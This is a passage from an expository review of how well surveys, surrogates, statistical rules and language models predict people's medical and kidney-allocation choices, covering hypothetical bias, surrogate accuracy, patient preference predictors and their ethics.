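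The real questions also always came last. Sullivan chose this order because he expected people who had decided a real case to stick to their answers in a hypothetical one. With this order, practice, tiredness or second thoughts could have caused some of the changes. The order may also have hidden an effect of the stakes, if people repeated their earlier answers to save effort. Giving half of the participants a second hypothetical round instead of the real one would have separated these explanations.

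Sullivan has one piece of evidence that the real answers were better. Participants also divided small sums of money between strangers. Their ρ from the real transplant questions predicted how much they cared about equality in that task, while their ρ from the hypothetical questions added nothing significant. But the difference between the two estimated effects, 0.23 and 0.14, is within the margin of error. The money questions came after the real transplant questions and also involved real payments.

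People who would give a cat's kidney to whichever animal gains the most months might refuse to treat human patients that way. Cat owners and other participants gave similar answers, which is mildly reassuring about whether people took the task seriously but doesn't show that the results apply to human patients. Each participant also had only a one in 311 chance of deciding anything, which lowered the stakes.

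The agreement between the group's two sets of answers may not extend to other kinds of choice either. Picking cat B requires no more of the participant in the real round than in the hypothetical one, so she has little reason to shift toward either cat when the choice becomes real. Going to a pharmacy for heart screening takes up a person's own time, and the screening survey overestimated uptake by more than 50 percentage points. For a group, hypothetical answers about who should receive a kidney may therefore predict real choices better than answers about what people will do themselves.

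### Warning people about the bias

One remedy is a *cheap talk* script, which tells respondents before they start that people tend to answer differently when nothing is at stake, and asks them to choose as if the consequences were real. Economists developed it for surveys that ask how much people would pay for things such as environmental protection. In research on such surveys, Quaife and colleagues found that people typically overstated what they would pay by 25 to 300 percent, and that attempts to reduce the overstatement had mixed results.

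Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap talk script on a moral question in *Do we say what we do?* They asked 651 people in the Netherlands to choose between policies that would raise everyone's monthly health premium to make more donor organs usable. The policies differed in cost, in how many of 2,000 patients would die waiting, and in patients' quality of life after a transplant. A third of the respondents, chosen at random, saw no warning, another third read the script, and the rest read the script and answered a follow-up question about it.

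Without a warning, people were willing to pay €3.72 a month for every 100 lives saved. The script lowered this by €0.93, and the script with the question lowered it by €1.33. People would pay about €21 a month for a better quality of life, and this amount didn't change significantly, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a fall of about a fifth.

The warning also affected how people reacted to trading lives or health for money. In the group without a warning, religious respondents would pay €6.69 a month more than others to avoid a policy that saved money at patients' expense. That difference disappeared with either version of the warning.

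Nobody in the study paid a higher premium, so we can't compare their answers with real choices to see whether the warning corrected an exaggeration. Telling people that they tend to overstate will probably lower their answers whether or not they were overstating. If €3.72 was already accurate, the warning made the survey less accurate. Smeele and colleagues accept that they can't say whether the warning reduced hypothetical bias, and interpret the lower amounts as a sign that people thought more about cost.

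Researchers who have data on some real choices can use them to correct the model. Suppose a model gives everyone a 68.5 percent chance of accepting a vaccine, but only half of the people in a pilot project accept. Subtracting 0.78 from the utility of accepting lowers the prediction to 50 percent. This corrects the predicted total for similar people in similar conditions, but it doesn't show which of them will refuse. It also leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, so any error in the trade-offs remains. Researchers can't make this correction for a product that doesn't exist yet.

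### Is behaviour the better standard?

All of these comparisons treat what people do as the correct answer. It is the correct answer for someone ordering vaccine, but it may not be for someone who wants to know what people value, because real choices also reflect what people can afford, what they are used to and what is available to them.

Zhang and colleagues describe a Dutch study of how patients choose a hospital. From a survey, researchers predicted that 58.5 percent of breast cancer patients would go to the hospital known for better care. Only 21.7 percent did, and most of the others went somewhere nearer. The survey may have overstated how much patients care about quality. But it also told patients how good each hospital was, which they may not have known when they made the real choice, and answering it didn't require them to arrange six weeks of transport. A planner deciding how many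 beds each hospital needs should use the 21.7 percent. If the question is whether patients would benefit from better information or help with travel, the higher figure may be a better guide to what they want.

A prediction can fail for two different reasons. Suppose two people say they would accept a vaccine, and neither turns up. The first decided that she didn't trust it after all, while the second couldn't leave work before the clinic closed. The model was wrong about what both people would do, but only the first case suggests that it was wrong about what someone values. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by asking, or by keeping the clinic open in the evening and seeing who comes.

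Agreement between a survey and behaviour can also mislead. Most Dutch parents accept whatever vaccines the national programme offers, and a parent who does so out of habit will match a model's prediction without weighing anything. Other people also influence real choices. In one of de Bekker-Grob's later studies, the views of partners, friends and health professionals affected mothers' decisions about childhood vaccination far more than the features of the vaccine did. Her team abandoned an earlier survey on prostate cancer treatment during testing because patients' choices depended so heavily on their doctors and partners.

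Sometimes the real situation changes what a person wants. In a study in Singapore, both models that researchers fitted to women's stated choices underestimated how many would have an epidural during labour. A woman who is calm may not be able to imagine how much pain will matter to her, in which case her later choice is better informed. Zhang and colleagues also give the example of a smoker who means to quit but then lights a cigarette. Few people would say that the cigarette shows what she really values. In both cases, whether to follow the stated choice or the behaviour depends on which the person would stand by afterwards. The same is true when someone gives two different answers to the same survey question.

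There is little real behaviour to compare with people's answers to the kidney scenarios. Even when someone has decided such a case, a choice made under pressure from a patient's family might be a worse guide to policy than an answer given calmly beforehand. For patients who have lost the capacity to decide, there is no real choice to compare with a stated one.

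## How well can families or statistics predict an incapacitated patient's choice?

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and can't choose a treatment, a relative usually decides for her. Ethicists call this person her *surrogate*. In many parts of the world, according to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, the surrogate is supposed to use *substituted judgment*. This means making the choice the patient would have made in these circumstances if she could still decide, even if the surrogate wants something else or thinks another choice would be better for her.

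*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the usual order of steps for making a decision for a patient who can't make it herself. Doctors and relatives should first follow what she said in advance, ideally in an advance directive. If she left no instructions, the surrogate should work out what she would have wanted from her values and past choices. If nobody knows anything about her values, the surrogate should choose whatever would benefit her most.

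Most people never write a directive, and those who do often don't say what they would want in the situation that arises. Directives usually cover resuscitation, breathing tubes and admission to hospital, but seldom feeding tubes or long periods on a ventilator (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*). Some forms ask about a treatment without saying what condition it would leave the patient in. A woman might write that she never wants to be kept alive by machines, thinking of a permanent coma. Her daughter may then have to decide about a few days on a ventilator for pneumonia, which her mother would probably survive.

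### How often relatives are right

Researchers test surrogates by giving a competent patient a scenario in which she can no longer decide, and asking whether she would want a particular treatment. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a scenario in which a stroke leaves the patient "in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine". Months later, her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. The question is whether she would have wanted the doctor to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

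The same three researchers had already combined 16 studies of this kind in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies used 151 scenarios, more than 90 percent of them about life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. In total, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 percent of the time.

Accuracy varies widely around that average, depending on the scenario. In a subset of scenarios that mostly concerned the patient's current health or familiar situations such as coma and resuscitation, surrogates were right 78 percent of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study of 50 pairs in which accuracy ranged from 57 to 81 percent across scenarios, and another of 60 pairs in which the range was 17 to 97 percent. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's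 decision-making is inadequate* summarises a different systematic review, which found that surrogates did better when the scenario was more extreme and when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

In the 2006 review, surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. In the study of 50 pairs, however, surrogates who had talked about the patient's preferences were more accurate, and in the study of 60 pairs, so were those who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But families who talk about dying may differ from other families in many ways, so the study of 50 pairs doesn't show that talking made the surrogates more accurate. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*,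 cite two randomized trials in which encouraging people to plan ahead didn't make their surrogates more accurate.

### Are surrogates better than chance?

Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time over thousands of answers, but some authors dismiss them altogether. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, for example, claims that they are no more reliable than chance. This is wrong if chance means tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

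But a surrogate can do better than a coin flip without knowing anything about the patient. If 80 percent of patients refuse a treatment, a surrogate who randomly guesses "refuse" 80 percent of the time will be right 68 percent of the time, which happens to match the review's average. To measure what surrogates know about the individual, researchers have to correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. Kappa can be close to zero even when agreement is high.

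Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) found such a case in a study of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates in an American emergency department. None of the patients was there for a stroke, but each imagined having one and made four decisions. The table shows how closely patients and surrogates agreed. The figures for chance and for the majority answer were calculated from the study's published counts.

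| Decision | Pairs who agreed | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Accuracy of always predicting the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 95% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 86% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| The drug or a trial with fixed odds of each treatment | 74% | 71% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| The drug or a trial that favours the treatment doing better so far | 49% | 50% | −0.02 | 58% |

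Bryant and colleagues warn against reading the low kappas as failure. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance agreement is so high that kappa has little room to rise. A different statistic showed fairly good to excellent agreement on the first three decisions. A doctor who asked these surrogates about the clot-dissolving drug would rarely have gone against a patient's wishes, but that was because almost everybody wanted the drug. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

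The last column is slightly unfair to the surrogates because it uses the majority answer of the same patients whose choices they were predicting. Some surrogates may also have given their own preference instead of a prediction, since they answered the same questions as the patients and then rated how sure they were that the patient had given the same answer. Still, a person who knew only what most patients wanted would have done better than the surrogates on all four decisions.

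The surrogates didn't seem to realise how little they knew. They were right about half the time on the last decision, but rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

### Nobody can check the answer

All of these figures compare a surrogate's prediction with what a competent person said about an imagined illness. Substituted judgment, however, requires the surrogate to predict what the patient would choose now, in her actual condition, if she could. Howard and colleagues quote a well-known guide in which Buchanan and Brock tell surrogates to imagine that the patient miraculously wakes for a few moments and decides for herself. Nobody can check the surrogate's prediction against that decision, because the patient won't wake to make it.

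An answer given in advance is the best available substitute for an incapacitated patient's current choice, but the patient may have misjudged what the illness would be like, or might have changed her answer a month later. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, puts the reliability of people's preferences about future medical decisions at only 60 to 80 percent, and argues that nobody can validate a predictor beyond that limit.

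If Kim's figures describe how often people repeat a yes-or-no answer, the highest possible accuracy is above those figures, as it was for digital twins. If everyone wavered equally on every question, repeat agreement of 60 to 80 percent would allow an accuracy of about 72 to 89 percent. A surrogate who is right 68 percent of the time may therefore be much closer to the best possible score than to the perfect score critics compare her with. Some of her errors will be cases where she correctly predicted the patient's usual view but the patient happened to say something else.

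Surrogates may predict less accurately in real decisions than in these tests. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that a surrogate at a bedside, unlike one filling in a questionnaire, has to absorb complicated medical facts while afraid or grieving.

### One rule for every patient

If surrogates are right mostly because they know what people in general want, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a rule that used no information about the individual. They based it on American surveys in which most people said that being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate was as bad as death or worse. In one survey, 75 percent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Many people also wanted life-saving treatment if it had even a 1 percent chance of returning them to a condition they found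 acceptable.

The rule therefore predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. Many of the older scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers counted a positively described prognosis as a yes and a negatively described one as a no.

They then applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. If 75 percent of patients had refused treatment in a scenario and the rule predicted refusal, its accuracy for that scenario was 75 percent. Across these scenarios, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent.

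The result is striking for such a crude rule, but the test left out many of the hard cases. The researchers excluded scenarios that didn't involve saving the patient's life and those with outcomes the surveys hadn't asked about. The rule predicts that a patient wants treatment even if it offers only a 1 percent chance of a recovery that would leave her able to think and speak but with a serious disability such as paralysis. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that many patients would insist on better odds.

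Equally accurate methods can also harm different patients. Suppose that 78 of 100 patients would refuse a life-sustaining treatment and 22 would want it. The rule predicts refusal for everyone, so it is right 78 times, but all 22 patients who want the treatment go without it. Surrogates who correctly predict 67 of the refusals and 11 of the acceptances are also right 78 times, but their mistakes leave 11 patients treated against their wishes and 11 without treatment they wanted. Anyone who thinks it is worse to let a patient die against her wishes than to keep her alive against them has a reason to prefer the surrogates.

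### From a rule to a probability

Identifying the patients whom a single rule gets wrong requires information about how they differ from everyone else. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes how researchers could build a *patient preference predictor* that uses such information. They would survey a representative sample of adults in a country or region, find which characteristics correlate with which treatment choices, and use the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

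The survey would have 110 to 130 questions. About 83 would be about the respondent, including age, religion, quality of life, attitudes to death and experience of intensive care. Six would ask about general goals, such as whether it is more important to live longer or to live well. The rest would ask about treatment, using 10 to 20 scenarios that vary in five ways:

- how impaired the patient's thinking is before treatment
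- how burdensome and risky the treatment is
- what condition it could leave her in
- how likely each outcome is
- how long each outcome would last

The alternative to treatment is always palliative care and death. This makes the survey similar to a discrete choice experiment, except that the researchers also want to know how the weights depend on who is answering.

Rid and Wendler leave the choice of statistical method open. In a logit model, each characteristic would add to or subtract from the utility of treatment compared with palliative care. Suppose a woman is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. Her son says that she is deeply religious and that she once looked after a relative with severe dementia. With invented weights, her prediction might look like this:

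| | Contribution to the utility of treatment |
|---|---|
| This injury and prognosis | −1.4 |
| Strong religious faith | +0.9 |
| Experience of caring for an incapacitated relative | −0.6 |
| Total | −1.1 |

The probability that she would want treatment is 1 / (1 + exp(1.1)), or 25 percent. If the model is well calibrated, withholding treatment from patients like her would be wrong for one in four of them.

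The prediction also depends on how her son describes her. Rid and Wendler worry that surrogates may project their own attitudes onto the patient when they describe her, as they may when they predict her choices. If he is religious and wrongly describes her as religious too, the correct total is −2.0 and the probability is 12 percent. A predictor based on facts that are harder to get wrong, such as age and sex, would depend less on the family but would include less information about what the patient cared about.

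Nobody knew in 2014 whether this extra information would make predictions more accurate, and Rid and Wendler had only indirect evidence. In a study of 401 people, the average person's preferences predicted patients' choices as well as the patients' chosen surrogates did. Adding age, education and other characteristics didn't improve the predictions. Rid and Wendler think this was probably because the participants were so alike. All were over 65, about 90 percent were white and about 80 percent were in good health or better. Their explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that these characteristics would improve predictions in a more varied group.

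A survey would also have trouble reaching the right people. Doctors would use the predictor for patients who left no clear instructions, many of whom avoided thinking about incapacity while they were well. Such people are also likely to turn down a long questionnaire about it. The data would then come mostly from people willing to discuss the subject, whose preferences may be different.

### What researchers have built since

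Rid and Wendler expected a pilot study to cost several million dollars and a full predictor perhaps tens of millions. About a decade later, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed the debate in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* and found no functional prototype that could predict patients' preferences in clinical practice. By 2026, according to Funer and Hempeler, researchers had begun the first studies of technical feasibility. Some newer proposals would use a language model trained on the patient's own words instead of a survey of other people.

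Balch and colleagues looked for evidence in a related task where researchers can check the predictions. They reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how competent patients would rate their health or satisfaction after a medical event, most often an orthopaedic operation. Many studies sorted patients into two groups, such as those who improved noticeably and those who didn't. The median of the best reported areas under the curve was 0.77 (guessing would score 0.5), and Balch and colleagues describe overall performance as poor to moderate.

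The patient's own ratings from before the event were usually the most important information in studies that examined what mattered most. This suggests that a predictor needs to know more about a patient than her age and background. But predicting how someone will feel about a new knee is only loosely related to predicting whether she would accept life support, and a patient can be glad to have survived an operation she would have refused.

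### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

A predictor might correctly conclude that a woman would refuse a ventilator because most women of her age and education do, without any information about her own beliefs. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that even a correct prediction of this kind threatens her autonomy, because medical decisions should reflect a patient's own values instead of broad correlations with age, race or income.

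Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares predicting a patient's choice from statistics to convicting a defendant on statistics alone. If 90 of the 100 people at a concert climbed over the fence without paying, each has a 90 percent chance of being guilty, but few people think a court should convict any of them on that basis alone. Convicting someone on the word of a witness who is right 90 percent of the time seems acceptable, even though the risk of error is the same, because the witness saw that particular person.

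One reply is that a court can acquit when the evidence is poor, while a hospital has no neutral option, because giving treatment and withholding it are both decisions about the patient's life. A hospital could still choose to preserve life whenever it has only statistics, but if most such patients would have refused treatment, it would usually be treating people against their wishes.

Defenders can also point out that a surrogate's judgment is a prediction too, and often a poor one. This is a good answer when the surrogate is guessing, but it is less convincing when a daughter remembers that her mother watched a sister die on a ventilator and said she would never want that. A survey of other people can't contain this evidence, and doctors would have good reason to trust it over the average. Rid and Wendler's survey would include questions about values and goals, which partly meets the objection,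 but the predictor would still use the answers only to identify what similar people chose.

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a perfect prediction would only identify a patient's preference, whereas a patient who signs a directive has made a decision and authorised others to act on it. They conclude that researchers should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting their preferences. Supporters of the predictor can accept this, since they propose using it only when a patient has no directive or the directive doesn't settle the matter.

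Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) argue in *Substituted Judgment* that the evidence undermines the moral basis of substituted judgment itself. On that view, improving the predictions would be the wrong response to inaccurate surrogates, because a patient's hypothetical choice may not be the right goal.

### Would it treat groups fairly?

A predictor can be accurate for most people and inaccurate for a minority. Suppose researchers survey 900 people from a group in which 80 percent would refuse a treatment and 100 from a group in which 40 percent would. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right 76 percent of the time overall, but only 40 percent of the time for the smaller group. If the predictor takes group membership into account, it predicts that everyone in the smaller group wants treatment, which is right for 60 percent of them but wrong for the 40 people who would refuse it.

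Shalowitz and colleagues reply that their approach doesn't assume that everyone of the same race, sex or religion wants the same thing, because it uses only associations that the data support and accounts for their strength. This is true of a well-built model that reports a probability, but a doctor who has to choose one treatment may still end up treating everyone in the group alike.

Howard and colleagues warn that an accurate prediction may reflect an injustice. African Americans are more likely than others to want aggressive treatment at the end of life, partly because they don't trust medical staff to do everything possible for them. A predictor that learned this pattern might correctly predict the treatment a patient would have asked for, but treat her distrust as an ordinary preference. Leaving race out of the predictor could make its predictions less accurate for these same patients.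 Howard and colleagues suggest that an independent board oversee the predictor and that people from all groups help develop it. The board would have to require separate tests for each group, since only six of the 68 studies that Balch and colleagues reviewed explicitly examined fairness.

### Who gets the final say?

The 2007 paper considered using the statistical rule either to replace surrogates or to help them. Rid and Wendler's later proposal keeps the family involved. Its mildest version gives the prediction to doctors and relatives as one more piece of information. In a stronger version, doctors follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects, and in the strongest, they depart from it only for a compelling reason. The strongest version would clearly shift power away from families, and critics whom Refolo and colleagues review fear that doctors would gain that power.

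Not every surrogate wants the power to decide for a patient. Howard and colleagues cite research in which a third of those who made decisions for relatives in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82 percent of those who made end-of-life decisions. Much of the distress comes from not knowing what the patient would have wanted, so a prediction might relieve it, but it might also add to it. A daughter who was sure that her mother would refuse treatment could learn that 40 percent of similar patients accept it, and wonder for years whether she was wrong.

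Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates who had each made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. The researchers explained the predictor and asked what they thought of it, on the assumption that it would make surrogates more accurate. Twenty-one of the 26 supported the idea. Some said it would give them a starting point. One woman, who was deciding for her husband of more than 60 years, thought it might reassure people that they weren't alone.

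But 24 of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use a predictor, because they felt that having the responsibility should give them the authority. Five worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny patients expensive care. Several saw no need for one because they believed they already knew what the patient wanted, though studies of surrogate accuracy give reason to doubt this.

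The paper is inconsistent about why five people opposed the idea. Its abstract says that all five based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what she would have chosen, but the detailed results give that reason for only two. The others' concerns included bias and how anyone would get accurate information about a patient who had no close family. The sample was small, and clinicians at four urban hospitals chose participants they knew, so the figures can't show how common these opinions are among surrogates generally.

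Patients seem to like the idea too. In a survey of 1,169 patients that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9 percent would want doctors and relatives to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent wouldn't. Like the surrogates, these patients were judging a tool that nobody had built, and their support might fall if it proved no more accurate than their families.

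Patients and surrogates often disagree about what a surrogate should do. Howard and colleagues report that most patients want their loved ones to make the decision, but also that most care more about an accurate prediction of their wishes than about sparing their family stress. Yet in one study, mostly of white, educated American women, 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A patient could therefore choose her husband because she trusts him to follow her wishes, while he intends to do what he thinks is best for her.

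Howard and colleagues suggest that patients settle this in advance by discussing with their surrogate how to decide and recording in a directive whether they want a predictor used. If the two can't agree, the patient can choose another surrogate. This would work well for people who plan ahead, but a predictor is mainly meant for those who don't.

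## Can a language model learn one person's preferences from written answers?

The survey-based predictor that Rid and Wendler proposed relies on what other people chose. Many patients also leave evidence of their own preferences, such as years of messages to friends or answers to a doctor's questions about what matters to them. A logit model can't use most of this evidence until someone turns it into attributes and numbers. A *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes ordinary text as input, so researchers have begun testing whether it can predict what a particular person would choose. To be worth using, it would have to compare well with relatives, who predict the patient's choice correctly about 68 percent of the time.

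### Three ways to personalize a model

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's *parameters*, which are billions of numbers. To make predictions about one person, a researcher can leave those parameters as they are or change them.

The easiest method, *few-shot prompting*, needs no further training. It puts the person's earlier answers in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. A researcher might describe ten pairs of kidney patients, state whom the respondent picked in each, and ask whom she would pick in an eleventh. Anyone can check which of her answers the model received. However, few-shot prompting doesn't explicitly search for the weights that best explain those ten answers, as the program that fits a logit model does. The language model produces a reply that its general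 training makes likely after that prompt.

*Fine-tuning* changes the parameters by continuing the training on a smaller collection of texts. If these are one woman's emails, the model becomes more likely to produce the words and opinions they contain. Changing every parameter is expensive, so researchers often use a *low-rank* method, which keeps the original parameters and adds a small correction. If W is a table of parameters inside the model, the corrected table is

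W + B × A,

where B has many rows but few columns, and A has few rows but many columns. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the training has to set only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on texts from many people. A model fine-tuned on a group's kidney decisions can predict the choice of someone outside the group without any of that person's answers, much as a population-based predictor would. A researcher could then personalize the model by adding the person's answers to the prompt.

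### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed fine-tuning a language model on material from a single patient to predict that patient's preferences. Their opening case is a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury when her heart stops. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse the tube, while her own writing might suggest she would want it.

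The proposal comes in five versions, which use different data and can be combined.

| Version | What the model would learn from |
|---|---|
| Personal writing | Emails, blogs and social media, perhaps with health records and transcribed conversations with doctors |
| Direct questions | Her answers, while competent, about treatments she might face |
| Choice experiments | Her choices between options that force trade-offs, perhaps in a phone app or a waiting room |
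| Surrogates' answers | What relatives and others close to her report about her preferences |
| Population data | Any of the above, added to a model that has first learned from surveys or health records of many people |

The predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would want, and how certain and strong that preference was. It would also estimate how she would want others to decide for her, including how much say her family should have. Researchers could train the model more times on her medical records than on, say, her shopping history, to give the records more influence.

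In 2024 the evidence that a language model could learn one person's preferences from written answers was indirect. A model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings had given answers to new questions that were convincingly similar to his own. But a model that can reproduce how someone argues about philosophy may not be able to predict whether they would accept a ventilator.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their critics and now describe a version in which an AI system interviews a person at length about medical decisions and the values behind them. They still had no finished prototype of their own. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine, the Singapore medical school where several of them work, describes a "patient co-pilot" that uses structured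 scenarios to learn how someone weighs longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. Both ideas rely less on whatever a patient happened to write and more on questions designed for the purpose, which makes the predictor more like a discrete choice experiment.

In the 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues also clarify that the predictor should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper preferences and values, even if she would choose differently. For example, a patient might fear needles so much that she would refuse an intravenous drug she badly needs, and they don't want the predictor to copy that refusal. This is a reasonable aim for a doctor, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If she refuses the drug in a survey and the predictor recommends it, a test on held-out choices will score the recommendation as a mistake, though the predictor's designers might consider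 it a success. Someone would have to ask her whether she stands by the refusal.

### Tests with real people

Thiha and colleagues tested a system based on "dilemma training" in August 2026 with 12 patients and their surrogates. The system predicted 81.7 percent of the patients' decisions correctly. Surrogates predicted 55.0 percent correctly on their own and 61.7 percent with the system's help. Adding patients' scenario answers and free text to their ratings of their values raised the system's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

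The three scores match 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, which would be five decisions for each of the 12 patients. If there were 60 predictions, a simple 95 percent confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 70 to 89 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because decisions by the same patient aren't independent. If the system happened to suit two or three patients unusually well, it would look much better than it is.

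The surrogates also did worse than the 68 percent average from earlier research, so part of the system's lead may reflect difficult scenarios or a group of relatives who happened to predict poorly. If the system had each patient's recent answers to similar dilemmas and the surrogates didn't, the comparison reflects the value of those answers as much as that of the system. Relatives who had read the answers might have done better too.

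The result for assisted surrogates matters more for hospitals, since nearly everyone who proposes such a system wants a person to make the final decision. Help from the system gave surrogates only four more correct answers out of 60. If that help included the system's predictions, surrogates must have departed from them at least 12 times, because copying them all would have produced 49 correct answers. An accurate predictor may therefore do little for patients if relatives trust their own judgment more than its predictions.

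Sim and colleagues (2025) designed an AI agent for people who may have to depend on a stranger, such as a public guardian, for critical medical decisions. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports that 15 people trained the agent in four workshops. They described the activities they valued, their goals for care and what they would give up for more time. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to terminal illness and an unresolved family conflict. In each, they made their own choice before they saw the agent's recommendation, so the recommendation couldn't influence that choice. Between scenarios they could adjust their preferences and argue with the agent.

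Participants agreed with the agent in 86.7 percent of decisions, which would be 65 out of 75. The agent could have matched some of these decisions without learning anything about the individual, since nearly everyone would probably want treatment for a treatable infection. Researchers could test whether one participant's agent predicts her choices better than another participant's agent does.

A third system came from two of the proposal's critics, Starke and Jox, who had doubted that language models could predict patients' preferences. They and their co-authors later built a prototype using somewhat different machine-learning methods. Earp and colleagues report that its average accuracy was "up to 70.6%", close to the usual figure for surrogates. The phrase "up to" suggests that this was the best score among several versions, in which case it is partly due to luck.

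Defenders of the personalized predictor also cite a study in which a language model received transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and predicted their answers to a general survey of social attitudes. Earp and colleagues treat the result as about 85 percent accuracy, which they say would be much better than most surrogates. But they explain elsewhere in the paper that the 85 percent is relative to how often people repeated their own answers after two weeks, as with digital twins. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the model would have been right about 68 percent of the time. That would still be good on questions with several possible answers, but it can't be compared with surrogates' accuracy on yes-or-no treatment decisions.

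### GPT-4 and the cancer treatments

A language model does less well when it can learn only from a list of choices. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a discrete choice experiment about cancer care. They used real patients' answers to create 50 synthetic patients, each with 48 choices between two treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on the patient's health and out-of-pocket cost. GPT-4 received some of each patient's choices and predicted others.

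*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 was about 70 percent accurate on 20 held-out questions. Its accuracy was 53 percent with five examples, barely better than chance, and 64 percent with ten, after which it levelled off.

Five examples would be too few for almost any method. The treatments differed on four attributes, so even a simple logit model has four weights to estimate, and many sets of weights would fit five choices equally well. GPT-4's accuracy may have levelled off because it makes poor use of a long list of examples, or because it was already close to the best possible score. If the synthetic patients' answers included random errors, and the better treatment was typically better by one unit of utility, no predictor could be right more than about 73 percent of the time. Fitting a logit model to the same examples would help separate these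 explanations. If it reached 80 percent, GPT-4 would be failing to use some of the information in the examples.

The synthetic patients also had similar preferences. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 follow-up, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the earlier data as homogeneous and test whether a language model can predict choices when patients want different things. A personalized predictor needs to be tested this way. Suppose nearly all patients put survival well ahead of cost. Ten choices by one patient would then show what nearly all of them want, and GPT-4 could predict her next choice without learning anything that distinguishes her from the rest. If half of the patients put cost first, the same score would be much stronger evidence that GPT-4 had learned individual preferences.

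### Kidney choices again

Dickerson and colleagues found a similar limit in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, which looks at choices between kidney patients. In one experiment, they put examples of a person's choices in the prompt, but this barely helped the models predict that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same kind of answers was right 82 percent of the time, or 76 percent when people could also decline to choose. Across all its experiments, the paper covers nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

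The small network's task was easier because it received a few numbers per patient and was trained only to match people's kidney choices. A language model is trained on many kinds of text and then has to find the pattern in a few lines. A fitted model is therefore likely to be both more accurate and cheaper for choices between patients described by three or four attributes.

Even so, 82 percent accuracy may not mean that the network learned individual preferences. On the 14 fixed pairs in the main experiment, always predicting the majority's choice would be right about 83 percent of the time. If the test for individuals used similar pairs, the network may have learned mostly the preferences that people share.

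The models also had tendencies that most people didn't share. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people chose the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models made the same choice as most people on those pairs, but chose differently when the patients also differed in age or drinking. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people think about how the decision affects the patient's family, while some models' choices depend much less on that effect.

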